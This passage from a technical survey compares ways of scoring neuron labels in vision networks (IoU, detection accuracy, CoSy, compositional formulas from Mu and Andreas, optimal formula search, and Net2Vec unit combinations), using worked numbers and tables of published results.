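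Each score was tested by damaging a correct description in two ways. The missing labels test removes the concept label from a random half of the inputs that have it, which imitates a description that is too narrow. The extra labels test adds the label to other inputs at random until twice as many have it, which imitates a description that is too broad. A reliable score should fall in both cases.

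Suppose a unit is active on exactly the 100 inputs, out of 10,000, that show a concept. All four scores below start at 1.

| Score | Half the labels removed | Number of labels doubled |
|---|---|---|
| IoU | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Share of active inputs that show the concept | 0.5 | 1 |
| Share of the concept's inputs that activate the unit | 1 | 0.5 |
| Accuracy (share of inputs where the lists agree) | 0.995 | 0.99 |

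As in the example of the "pet" unit, the second score misses a description that is too broad, and the third misses one that is too narrow. Accuracy falls only slightly in both tests, and hardly at all for rarer concepts. If 10 of 100,000 inputs showed the concept, removing half of the labels would lower accuracy by 0.00005.

Oikarinen and colleagues ran the tests on units from image and language networks in eight settings, and on simulated units that match a concept perfectly. To pass, a score had to fall by more than 0.001 for over 90% of the units in every test. Only five scores passed: IoU, the F1 score, correlation, cosine similarity and AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve.

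They then compared the scores on units whose function is known, such as those in a network's final layer, where each unit stands for one class. They scored every pairing of a unit with a description and checked whether the correct pairs ranked above the incorrect ones. The last column of the table summarises this ranking. A value of 1 means the correct and incorrect pairs were perfectly separated, and about 0 is what guessing would give.

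| Score | Units whose score fell, labels removed | Units whose score fell, labels added | Ranking of known units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | 0.88 |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | 0.87 |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | 0.84 |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | 0.81 |
| Share of the concept's inputs that activate the unit | 45.7% | 99.8% | 0.80 |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | 0.72 |
| Share of active inputs that show the concept | 98.7% | 0% | 0.67 |

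IoU is a sound score but not the best one. Correlation probably ranks higher because it uses the activation values, whereas IoU reduces them to on or off, and no single activation cutoff suits every unit. The F1 score gives the same ranking as IoU because it equals 2 × IoU/(1 + IoU), which always rises with IoU. The IoU cutoff of 0.04 corresponds to an F1 score of about 0.077.

The 0% in the last row measures the quantity that raters estimate when they look at top images, so some of the labels raters accepted in 2017 may have been too general.

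These results do not transfer directly to network dissection. Final-layer units have no activation maps, so the ranking test could not use overlap between pixel masks. The researchers also chose the activation cutoff that worked best for each score on a separate set of units, while network dissection fixes it at the top 0.5%. Passing both tests is necessary but does not guarantee that a score will lead to the right label.

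### Scoring a label with generated images

Kopf and colleagues' method, CoSy, needs no labelled images. It gives a unit's description to a program that generates images from text, runs those images through the network, and compares the unit's activations with its activations on a control set of ordinary photographs. One of its scores, AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen generated image activates the unit more than a randomly chosen control image. For output units with known classes, the average AUC was 0.98 or 0.99 for the true class and between 0.44 and 0.49 for random classes, where chance is 0.5.

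With this approach, a researcher could generate pictures of window blinds or stairs and check whether they activate the crosswalk unit. But AUC in this form fails Oikarinen and colleagues' missing labels test. If a unit responds to all cats, generated pictures of black cats will activate it too, so "black cat" can score as well as "cat". CoSy's other score, the difference in average activation, fails the same test. Kopf and colleagues warn that generators may work poorly with abstract descriptions such as "white objects", which would make the method less useful for colours and textures.

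### Detection accuracy and activation coverage

A researcher can also keep the pixel masks and report more than one number for each label. La Rosa and colleagues recommend several, because each has its own weakness. Two of them divide the number of shared pixels by the size of one of the masks:

- **Detection accuracy** is the share of the label's pixels on which the unit is active.
- **Activation coverage** is the share of the unit's active pixels that lie inside the label.

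These are the recall and precision of the unit as a segmentation program. IoU combines them, so a label that is better on both always has the higher IoU. If one label is better on detection accuracy and another on activation coverage, the three scores can disagree. Suppose a unit is active on 1,000 pixels and compare three objects:

| Label | Label pixels | Shared pixels | Detection accuracy | Activation coverage | IoU |
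|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lamp | 1,000 | 300 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| wall | 12,000 | 600 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| clock | 60 | 50 | 0.83 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The unit's IoU is highest for "lamp", its activation coverage for "wall" and its detection accuracy for "clock". Most of its active pixels are on walls, but this may be only because walls are so common. It covers nearly every clock, but clocks account for just 5% of its activity. "Lamp" is a reasonable compromise, although 70% of the active pixels lie outside lamps.

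The term "detection accuracy" has two meanings. *Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units* (Makinwa, La Rosa and Capobianco, 2021) introduced it as the share of images containing a concept in which the unit's mask overlaps that concept. If lamps appear in 20 images and the unit is active on at least one lamp pixel in 12 of them, the score is 0.6, however little of each lamp the unit covers. La Rosa and colleagues call this score "sample coverage" and use "detection accuracy" for a version that counts pixels instead of images. A reported value is therefore hard to interpret without its formula.

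Makinwa and colleagues used their score, detection accuracy, to compare network dissection's single labels with combinations of three concepts. IoU was higher for the combination in nearly every unit of four networks. Detection accuracy was higher for the single label in 56% of units in a ResNet-18 and 38% in an AlexNet, and the other two networks were close to the ResNet-18. So for a large share of units, which description looks better depends on the score.

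They also checked which score better tracks the network's performance. For each unit of the ResNet-18, they took the images that both activated the unit and contained its label, and measured how often the network classified them correctly. Across units, this classification accuracy had a correlation of 0.58 with the detection accuracy of the single labels and only 0.04 with their IoU. The result suggests that consistent detection matters more to the network than precise outlines. But this is only a correlation, and some objects, such as beds, may be both easy for a unit to detect and typical of scenes that are easy to classify.

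High activation coverage can be uninformative when a concept appears almost everywhere in the images. La Rosa and Gilpin scored units of a bird classifier on bird photographs, using masks from a segmentation model with a fixed list of everyday classes. In the highest activation range, the labels had an average activation coverage of 0.674 but a detection accuracy of 0.033 and an IoU of 0.029. Many of the labels were general, such as "bird" or "animal". A bird classifier tends to respond to birds, so the regions with such a label contain most of a unit's activations, but the label does not distinguish one unit from another.

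In La Rosa and Gilpin's user study, raters gave the general labels 3.83 out of 5 for alignment with the highlighted regions. They gave the more specific labels from a custom word list 3.32, although those labels had higher IoU. For relevance to the task, the specific labels scored 4.30 and the general labels 2.59. Human ratings can therefore depend on the question, even when raters see the same images.

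### Whether the network uses the unit

All these measures compare a unit's activations with a description of the input, so Freiesleben's objection to overlap applies to them too: they do not show whether the network uses the unit. A unit could match "snow" perfectly and still have little effect on the output if the later layers gave it almost no weight.

La Rosa and colleagues go slightly further with label masking, which hides everything in an image except the labelled region and measures how similar the unit's activations remain. If a unit labelled "airplane" stops responding when the sky is hidden, the surroundings were part of what activated it. This helps to identify the cause of the unit's response, but it does not measure the unit's effect on later layers.

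In 2020, Bau and colleagues measured how setting units of VGG-16 to zero, without retraining the network, affected its accuracy at classifying scenes. For each scene class, they ranked the 512 units of the last convolutional layer by how much removing each one reduced accuracy at telling that class from the others. They ranked the units on training images and measured the results on separate validation images, so that the ranking could not be fitted to the images used to test it.

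| Units removed | Accuracy for "ski resort" (chance is 50%) | Accuracy over all 365 classes (chance is 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| the 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| the 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Twenty units were nearly enough for the network to recognise ski resorts, and it could hardly recognise them without those units. The pattern held across the 365 classes, where removing the 492 units least important to a class reduced accuracy by an average of only 3.6%.

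The labels of the four most important units for ski resorts, such as "snow" and "mountain", fit the class, but removing the units tests whether they matter, not whether their labels are correct. If the "snow" unit responded to any large white surface, removing it would harm the recognition of ski resorts just as much. A stricter test would first use the label to predict which classes the network will recognize less well without the unit, for example other snowy scenes but not white kitchens, and then remove the unit.

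Bau and colleagues found some evidence for the labels by studying images altered to fool the network. They changed a photograph of a ski resort, in ways a person could not see, until the network classified it as a bedroom. The activations of the units labelled "snow", "mountain", "house" and "tree" fell, while those of the units labelled "bed", "person head" and "sofa" rose in places where the photograph showed no such objects. The labels therefore helped explain the network's mistake.

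One unit in an image generator matched windows well enough to predict, with 78.2% accuracy, whether a generated picture would contain a large window. Some pictures had large windows even though the unit was inactive, so other units probably help draw them.

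## Scoring combinations of concepts and of units

Network dissection compares one unit with one concept at a time. If a unit responds to two unrelated objects, its label names only one of them. If a layer represents a concept through several units, each may match it too poorly to count as a detector. Some later researchers matched a unit with several concepts, and others matched a concept with several units. Both changes raise IoU, partly because the combinations describe the network better and partly because they have more freedom to fit the data.

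### Formulas in place of single concepts

*Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) gives each unit a logical formula, called a compositional explanation, that joins concepts with OR, AND and NOT. "Horse OR dog" covers pixels with either label, "horse AND brown" covers pixels with both, and "horse AND NOT brown" covers horse pixels not labelled brown. Each formula produces a label mask, so the IoU calculation stays the same.

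Suppose a unit is active on 100,000 pixels, of which 40,000 are on horses and 35,000 on pool tables. Half of all horse pixels are brown, but only 2,000 of the 40,000 horse pixels that activate the unit are, so it responds mostly to horses that are not brown.

| Formula | Label pixels | Shared pixels | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| horse | 100,000 | 40,000 | 0.25 |
| pool table | 80,000 | 35,000 | 0.24 |
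| horse OR pool table | 180,000 | 75,000 | 0.37 |
| horse AND NOT brown | 50,000 | 38,000 | 0.34 |
| (horse AND NOT brown) OR pool table | 130,000 | 73,000 | 0.46 |

Network dissection would label this unit "horse" and leave out nearly half of what the unit responds to. The last formula includes both objects and the colour preference.

Mu and Andreas tested the method on the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, using the 1,105 Broden concepts that occur in ADE20K. One unit matched "bookcase" with an IoU of 0.063, and the best three-concept formula they found for it, "bookcase OR fire station OR book", scored 0.098. This unit seems to respond to unrelated things. Another unit matched "bullring" with an IoU of about 0.05, but longer formulas that added volleyball courts, baseball fields and tennis courts raised the IoU to 0.17, so this unit seems to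 respond to sports fields in general.

### Searching for a formula

There are far too many formulas to score them all, so Mu and Andreas used beam search, which keeps only the most promising candidates at each length:

1. Score every single concept and keep the 10 with the highest IoU.
2. Join each of the 10 to every other concept with each operator. With 1,105 concepts and three operators, this makes about 33,000 new formulas.
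3. Score the new formulas and keep the best 10.
4. Repeat until the formulas reach the maximum length, then give the unit the best one found.

Keeping several candidates matters because the best formula may not include the best single concept. For example, one unit's best single concept was "shelf" (0.033), but its three-concept formula was "slum OR toilet OR pantry" (0.062).

The average IoU over all units rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts, an increase of 68%. Longer formulas added little more.

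Formulas also distinguished units that had the same label. With one concept, 15 units had the label "pool table", and only 42% of the labels in use belonged to a single unit. With three concepts, 97% of the formulas belonged to a single unit. This is weaker evidence of specialised units than it seems, because with billions of possible formulas, two similar units will rarely get exactly the same one. For example, some units matched "sink OR toilet OR bathtub" and others matched "sink OR toilet OR countertop", which may not be a meaningful difference.

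### Abstractions and unrelated concepts

A formula with several unrelated words can mean that a unit responds to several things, or that it responds to one thing Broden has no class for. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 units by hand to separate these cases and found a meaningful combination in 88 of them:

| Kind of formula | Units | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Related words | 50 | several kinds of tower |
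| Unrelated words with a shared appearance | 28 | "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" (vertical rails) |
| A narrower version of a concept | 10 | "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" |

The other 40 units, or 31%, responded to at least some unrelated concepts. The formula alone does not show whether a unit's concepts are related. "Cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" looks as arbitrary as "bookcase OR fire station OR book", and a person has to look at the images to see that the first three concepts share rails.

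Mu and Andreas also tested some formulas by editing photographs. The unit for water that is not blue contributes strongly to the class "swimming hole", and making the water blue in a photograph of one changed several networks' predictions to "grotto". Another unit contributes to "clean room" and also responds to ice and igloos. Pasting an igloo into a picture of a corridor changed the prediction from "corridor" to "clean room". These edits support particular words in the formulas, which a high IoU alone can't do. However, the examples were selected, the igloo edit did not have this effect on the other networks, and some edits worked only at certain sizes and positions.

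### Better explanation or looser fit

The best IoU can't fall as the maximum formula length grows, because the search can always keep the shorter formula.

Suppose a formula shares I pixels with the activation mask, and the two masks together cover U pixels. Adding a concept with OR brings in s active pixels that the formula had missed and e inactive ones. The active pixels were already part of the union, so the IoU becomes

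(I + s) / (U + e)

This is higher than I/U whenever s/e, the ratio of active to inactive pixels that the new concept adds, is greater than I/U. If the IoU is 0.06, adding a concept raises it when the unit is active on more than about 5.7% of the pixels the concept adds. That is about eleven times the 0.5% expected by chance, but it is a low standard for saying that a unit responds to a concept.

Similarly, excluding a region with AND NOT raises the IoU if the region's ratio of active to inactive pixels is below the current IoU. "NOT ceiling" can therefore appear in a formula even if the unit is active on some ceilings.

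As a formula's IoU rises, a new term must match the unit more closely to raise it further, which helps explain why the gains shrink. One unit scored 0.053 for "fireplace", 0.058 for "fireplace OR buffet OR pulpit" and 0.060 for a formula of ten terms that included "microwave" twice. The last seven terms added 0.002 and don't help a reader understand the unit.

Formulas also weaken the 0.04 cutoff for calling a unit a detector. Of units 0 to 31 in Mu and Andreas's results, 9 score below 0.04 with one concept, but all 32 pass with three. A cutoff that every unit passes does not separate interpretable units from others, so detector counts based on formulas are not comparable with the original ones.

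Makinwa and colleagues objected that researchers judge the result by IoU, the same score the search maximises, which favours long formulas by design. When they extended the formulas to ten concepts on the same kind of ResNet-18, the average IoU kept rising, but their detection accuracy generally fell. Detection accuracy is the share of images containing the label in which the unit is active on it.

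They then changed the search to stop adding concepts when detection accuracy no longer improved, while still ranking formulas by IoU. Under this rule, 245 of the 512 units kept a single concept. Makinwa and colleagues inspected these by hand and judged that for 179 of them the single concept summed up the longer formula. The new formulas' detection accuracy also correlated slightly more strongly with the network's classification accuracy (0.53) than that of fixed three-concept formulas did (0.49).

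Detection accuracy is also biased, but towards short formulas. Suppose a unit is active on the horses in 60 of 100 horse images and on the pool tables in 40 of 100 pool table images, with no image containing both. "Horse" scores 0.6, and "horse OR pool table" scores 100/200, or 0.5. When concepts never share an image, the score for an OR formula is an average of the separate scores, so it can't exceed the best of them. Choosing the formula with the highest score would therefore drop "pool table", even though the unit clearly responds to pool tables.

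A longer formula is therefore a better explanation when each added concept overlaps substantially with the unit's activations, and a looser fit when the gain comes from many small overlaps. A report could distinguish these cases by listing, for each concept in a formula, the share of its pixels on which the unit is active and the increase in IoU. Mu and Andreas, like Bau and colleagues, searched for explanations and scored them on the same images, so some of the rise from 0.059 to 0.099 may come from chance patterns in those images.

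### Finding the best formula with certainty

Beam search can miss the best formula because it discards weak candidates early. If "table AND dining room" scores poorly, the search drops it, even if adding one more concept would have produced the highest score.

In *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, La Rosa and Gilpin describe a search that always finds the best formula up to a given length. They count 1,198 Broden concepts, which can form about 15 billion formulas of up to three concepts. Ordinary beam search scored about nine formulas per second in their tests, so scoring all of them at that speed would take 54 years for one unit. Their search avoids scoring every formula by calculating limits on a formula's IoU without comparing masks pixel by pixel.

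They start from the version of IoU that divides the shared pixels by the unit's active pixels plus the extras, which are label pixels where the unit is inactive. They then divide the shared pixels and the extras into two kinds. A unique pixel has exactly one label in the dataset, and a common pixel has several. With U for unique and C for common,

IoU = (shared U + shared C) / (active pixels + extra U + extra C)

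The division helps because each operator has a predictable effect on unique pixels. No two concepts share a unique pixel, so OR adds the two concepts' counts, AND leaves no unique pixels, and AND NOT keeps all those of the first concept. The search can calculate these numbers exactly from stored counts. Only the common pixels are uncertain, because the overlap between two labels cannot be calculated from their counts alone.

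For common pixels, the search calculates a range for how much the concepts overlap. Suppose a unit is active on 100 pixels, of which 60 are common, and one concept covers 40 of the 60 while another covers 30. Since 40 + 30 is 10 more than 60, the concepts must overlap on at least 10 pixels, and they can't overlap on more than 30. Of the 500 common pixels where the unit is inactive, the concepts cover 50 and 100, so they overlap there on between 0 and 50. The IoU of the two concepts joined with AND is therefore between 10/(100 + 50), or 0.07, and 30/100, or 0.30.

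If the search already has a formula with a guaranteed IoU of at least 0.35, it can discard this one. To discard a partial formula, the search must also account for concepts it might still add, so it assumes the best possible additions. The search always continues with the candidate that has the highest upper limit on IoU and stops when no remaining candidate could beat the best formula found.

Broden is a difficult case because every pixel has a colour name, so colour labels often overlap with object, scene and texture labels. In a version of ADE20K with 847 concepts that never overlap, the search took 91 seconds per unit, compared with 450 for ordinary beam search. The table gives averages for 50 ResNet-18 units with Broden, using formulas of up to three concepts and a beam of five candidates.

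| Search | Formulas scored exactly | Time per unit | Best formula guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary beam search | 53,775 | 99 minutes | no |
| Beam search with La Rosa and colleagues' estimates | 43 | 1.7 minutes | no |
| Beam search with La Rosa and Gilpin's estimates | 27 | 2.1 minutes | no |
| Optimal search | 47 | 96 minutes | yes |

La Rosa and colleagues had already sped up beam search in 2023, using the size of each label and rectangles drawn around and inside it to estimate which formulas were worth scoring. All three beam searches return the same formulas, so the faster versions also miss any better formulas that the original misses.

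### How often beam search misses

La Rosa and Gilpin compared the formulas found by beam search with the optimal ones in three networks trained on Places365. The IoU columns cover only the units for which the two searches found different formulas.

| Network | Units with a different formula | Average IoU, beam search | Average IoU, optimal search |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 9% | 0.073 | 0.077 |
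| AlexNet | 23% | 0.046 | 0.049 |
| DenseNet-161 | 39% | 0.039 | 0.041 |

Some of the different formulas have the same IoU and differ only in how they connect the concepts. Excluding these, beam search found a lower-scoring formula for about 7% of the units in ResNet-18, 23% in AlexNet and 28% in DenseNet-161.

The loss in IoU is small on average, but it can matter for individual units. Beam search described one ResNet-18 unit as "balcony interior OR control tower OR dinette" (IoU 0.088), while the best formula was "(table AND dining room) OR balcony interior" (0.100). Mu and Andreas list what appears to be the same unit, and their search, which had a poor starting point, reached only 0.089 even with ten concepts.

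The optimal formula is not always the more sensible one. For another unit, beam search gave "butcher's shop OR rubble OR meat" (0.0687), and the optimal formula was "(pink AND mountain) OR butcher's shop" (0.0691). The first formula suggests that the unit responds to meat, while the second, which scores only 0.0004 higher, adds pink mountains. La Rosa and Gilpin acknowledge that several very different formulas can have similar scores. Listing every formula that scores close to the best would show readers how much of the description stays the same across them.

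Some formulas also imply claims that can't be tested on Broden. Beam search described one unit as "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which suggests that the unit ignores ball pits in dining rooms, but Broden has no images of this. The optimal search returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which has the same IoU but excludes only flowers in dining rooms, and Broden does have images of those.

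The guarantee covers only formulas built by adding one new concept at a time to the end. A formula such as "(horse AND brown) OR (car AND red)" joins two pairs, so neither search can produce it. The optimal search also slows down for units that match nothing well, because thousands of formulas have similar limits. La Rosa and Gilpin suggest using beam search for those units, since the best formula for an uninterpretable unit is of little interest.

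### Combining units to find a concept

Each formula still describes one unit. In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) instead chose a concept and learned which combination of units identifies it. They pointed out that a network usually needs far more concepts than a layer has units, so at least some concepts must depend on several units.

Their main tests used an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and the 682 Broden concepts that have pixel labels, which excludes scenes and textures. For each concept, the method works as follows:

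1. Turn each unit's activation map into ones and zeros with the usual activation threshold T_k, at the top 0.5%.
2. Give each unit a weight, and at every position add the weights of the units that are on.
3. Mark the positions where the sum is above zero, and enlarge the result to the size of the label mask.
4. Adjust the weights on training images until the marked area matches the concept as closely as possible, then calculate the IoU on separate validation images.

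For example, a combination for "dog" might give a weight of 2 to a unit for animal heads, 1 to a unit for fur and −1.5 to a unit for grass. A position where only the head unit is on has a sum of 2 and counts as dog, while a position where only the fur and grass units are on has a sum of −0.5 and does not. Positive weights work roughly like OR, and negative ones like AND NOT.

Fong and Vedaldi compared each combination with the best single unit, which they also chose on the training images. The table gives the share of concepts for which the combination was at least as good. The second row gives results for a simpler task, deciding whether an image contains the concept. This task also covers scenes and textures, and the combination is a weighted sum of the units' average activations.

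| Task | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marking the concept's pixels | 91.6% | 86.8% | 84.0% | 82.3% | 75.7% |
| Recognising images that contain it | 87.8% | 90.2% | 85.0% | 87.9% | 88.1% |

For some colours, combinations of units scored up to four times as high as the best single unit. Colours also needed the most units. In conv5, segmentation scores peaked at about 8 units for materials and parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours.

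Part of the gain for colours probably comes from the activation threshold, which limits how much of a common colour any single unit can cover. A combination of 128 units can be active at many more positions, so the gain for colours is weaker evidence that the network spreads a concept over many units than the gain for objects is. Objects cover less area and need only a few units.

The IoU in *Net2Vec* includes only images that contain the concept, so it is not comparable with Network Dissection's 0.04 cutoff. Suppose dogs cover 200,000 pixels, and a unit is active on 50,000 of them, on 50,000 other pixels in the same photographs and on 400,000 pixels in photographs without dogs. Network Dissection would give an IoU of 50,000/650,000, or 0.08, if all the photographs have object labels. The *Net2Vec* formula gives 50,000/250,000, or 0.20.

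The same choice affects what the combinations learn. The weights for "dog" are learned only from photographs with dogs, so they separate dogs from their surroundings but not necessarily from other animals. Fong and Vedaldi found that the weights closest to those for "dog" were those for "cat", with a cosine similarity of 0.81. Marking every cat as a dog would barely lower a combination's score in their evaluation.

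Individual units also contributed to several concepts. One conv5 unit responded to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows, and was among the evidence for all three. About 15% of conv1 units were the best single match for at least 20 concepts each, while many units in other layers were the best match for none.

### Concepts that no unit detects

Most classes in Broden have no detector in a given layer, but the results of Fong and Vedaldi show that this is poor evidence that the layer lacks the concept. If the best unit for "sheep" has a low score but a combination of 16 units segments sheep well, the layer contains the information in a form that network dissection can't find.

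Even when network dissection has found a unit that matches a concept, that unit can also miss the concept in most of its images. For "dog" and "train", the best single unit had an IoU of 0 in many photographs of the object, often because no activation in the photograph reached the threshold. The combinations of units marked a recognisable area in most photographs, including many with low IoU scores.

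Low scores for both the best unit and the combination are harder to interpret. The combinations that failed to beat a single unit were mostly for concepts with 10 to 100 training images, or for objects smaller than 1% of the image. In the recognition task, 103 of the 133 failures in conv5 were for concepts with at most 20 training images. With so few examples, the weights overfit, and a low score may reflect the dataset instead of the network.

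A high score for a combination of units does not support the original claim about single units. The recognition task uses a weighted sum of activations, so randomly rotating the layer's activations would not change the best possible result. The task can detect a concept in any weighted combination of the layer's units, but it can't show whether individual units have a special role.

In conv5, for 82% of the concepts with pixel labels, units with a higher IoU for the concept also tended to have larger positive weights in the combination of units for that concept. In conv1, this was true for only 47%. This suggests that in the later layers, the units network dissection would pick are usually among the main contributors to a combination, although a single unit rarely does as well as the combination.
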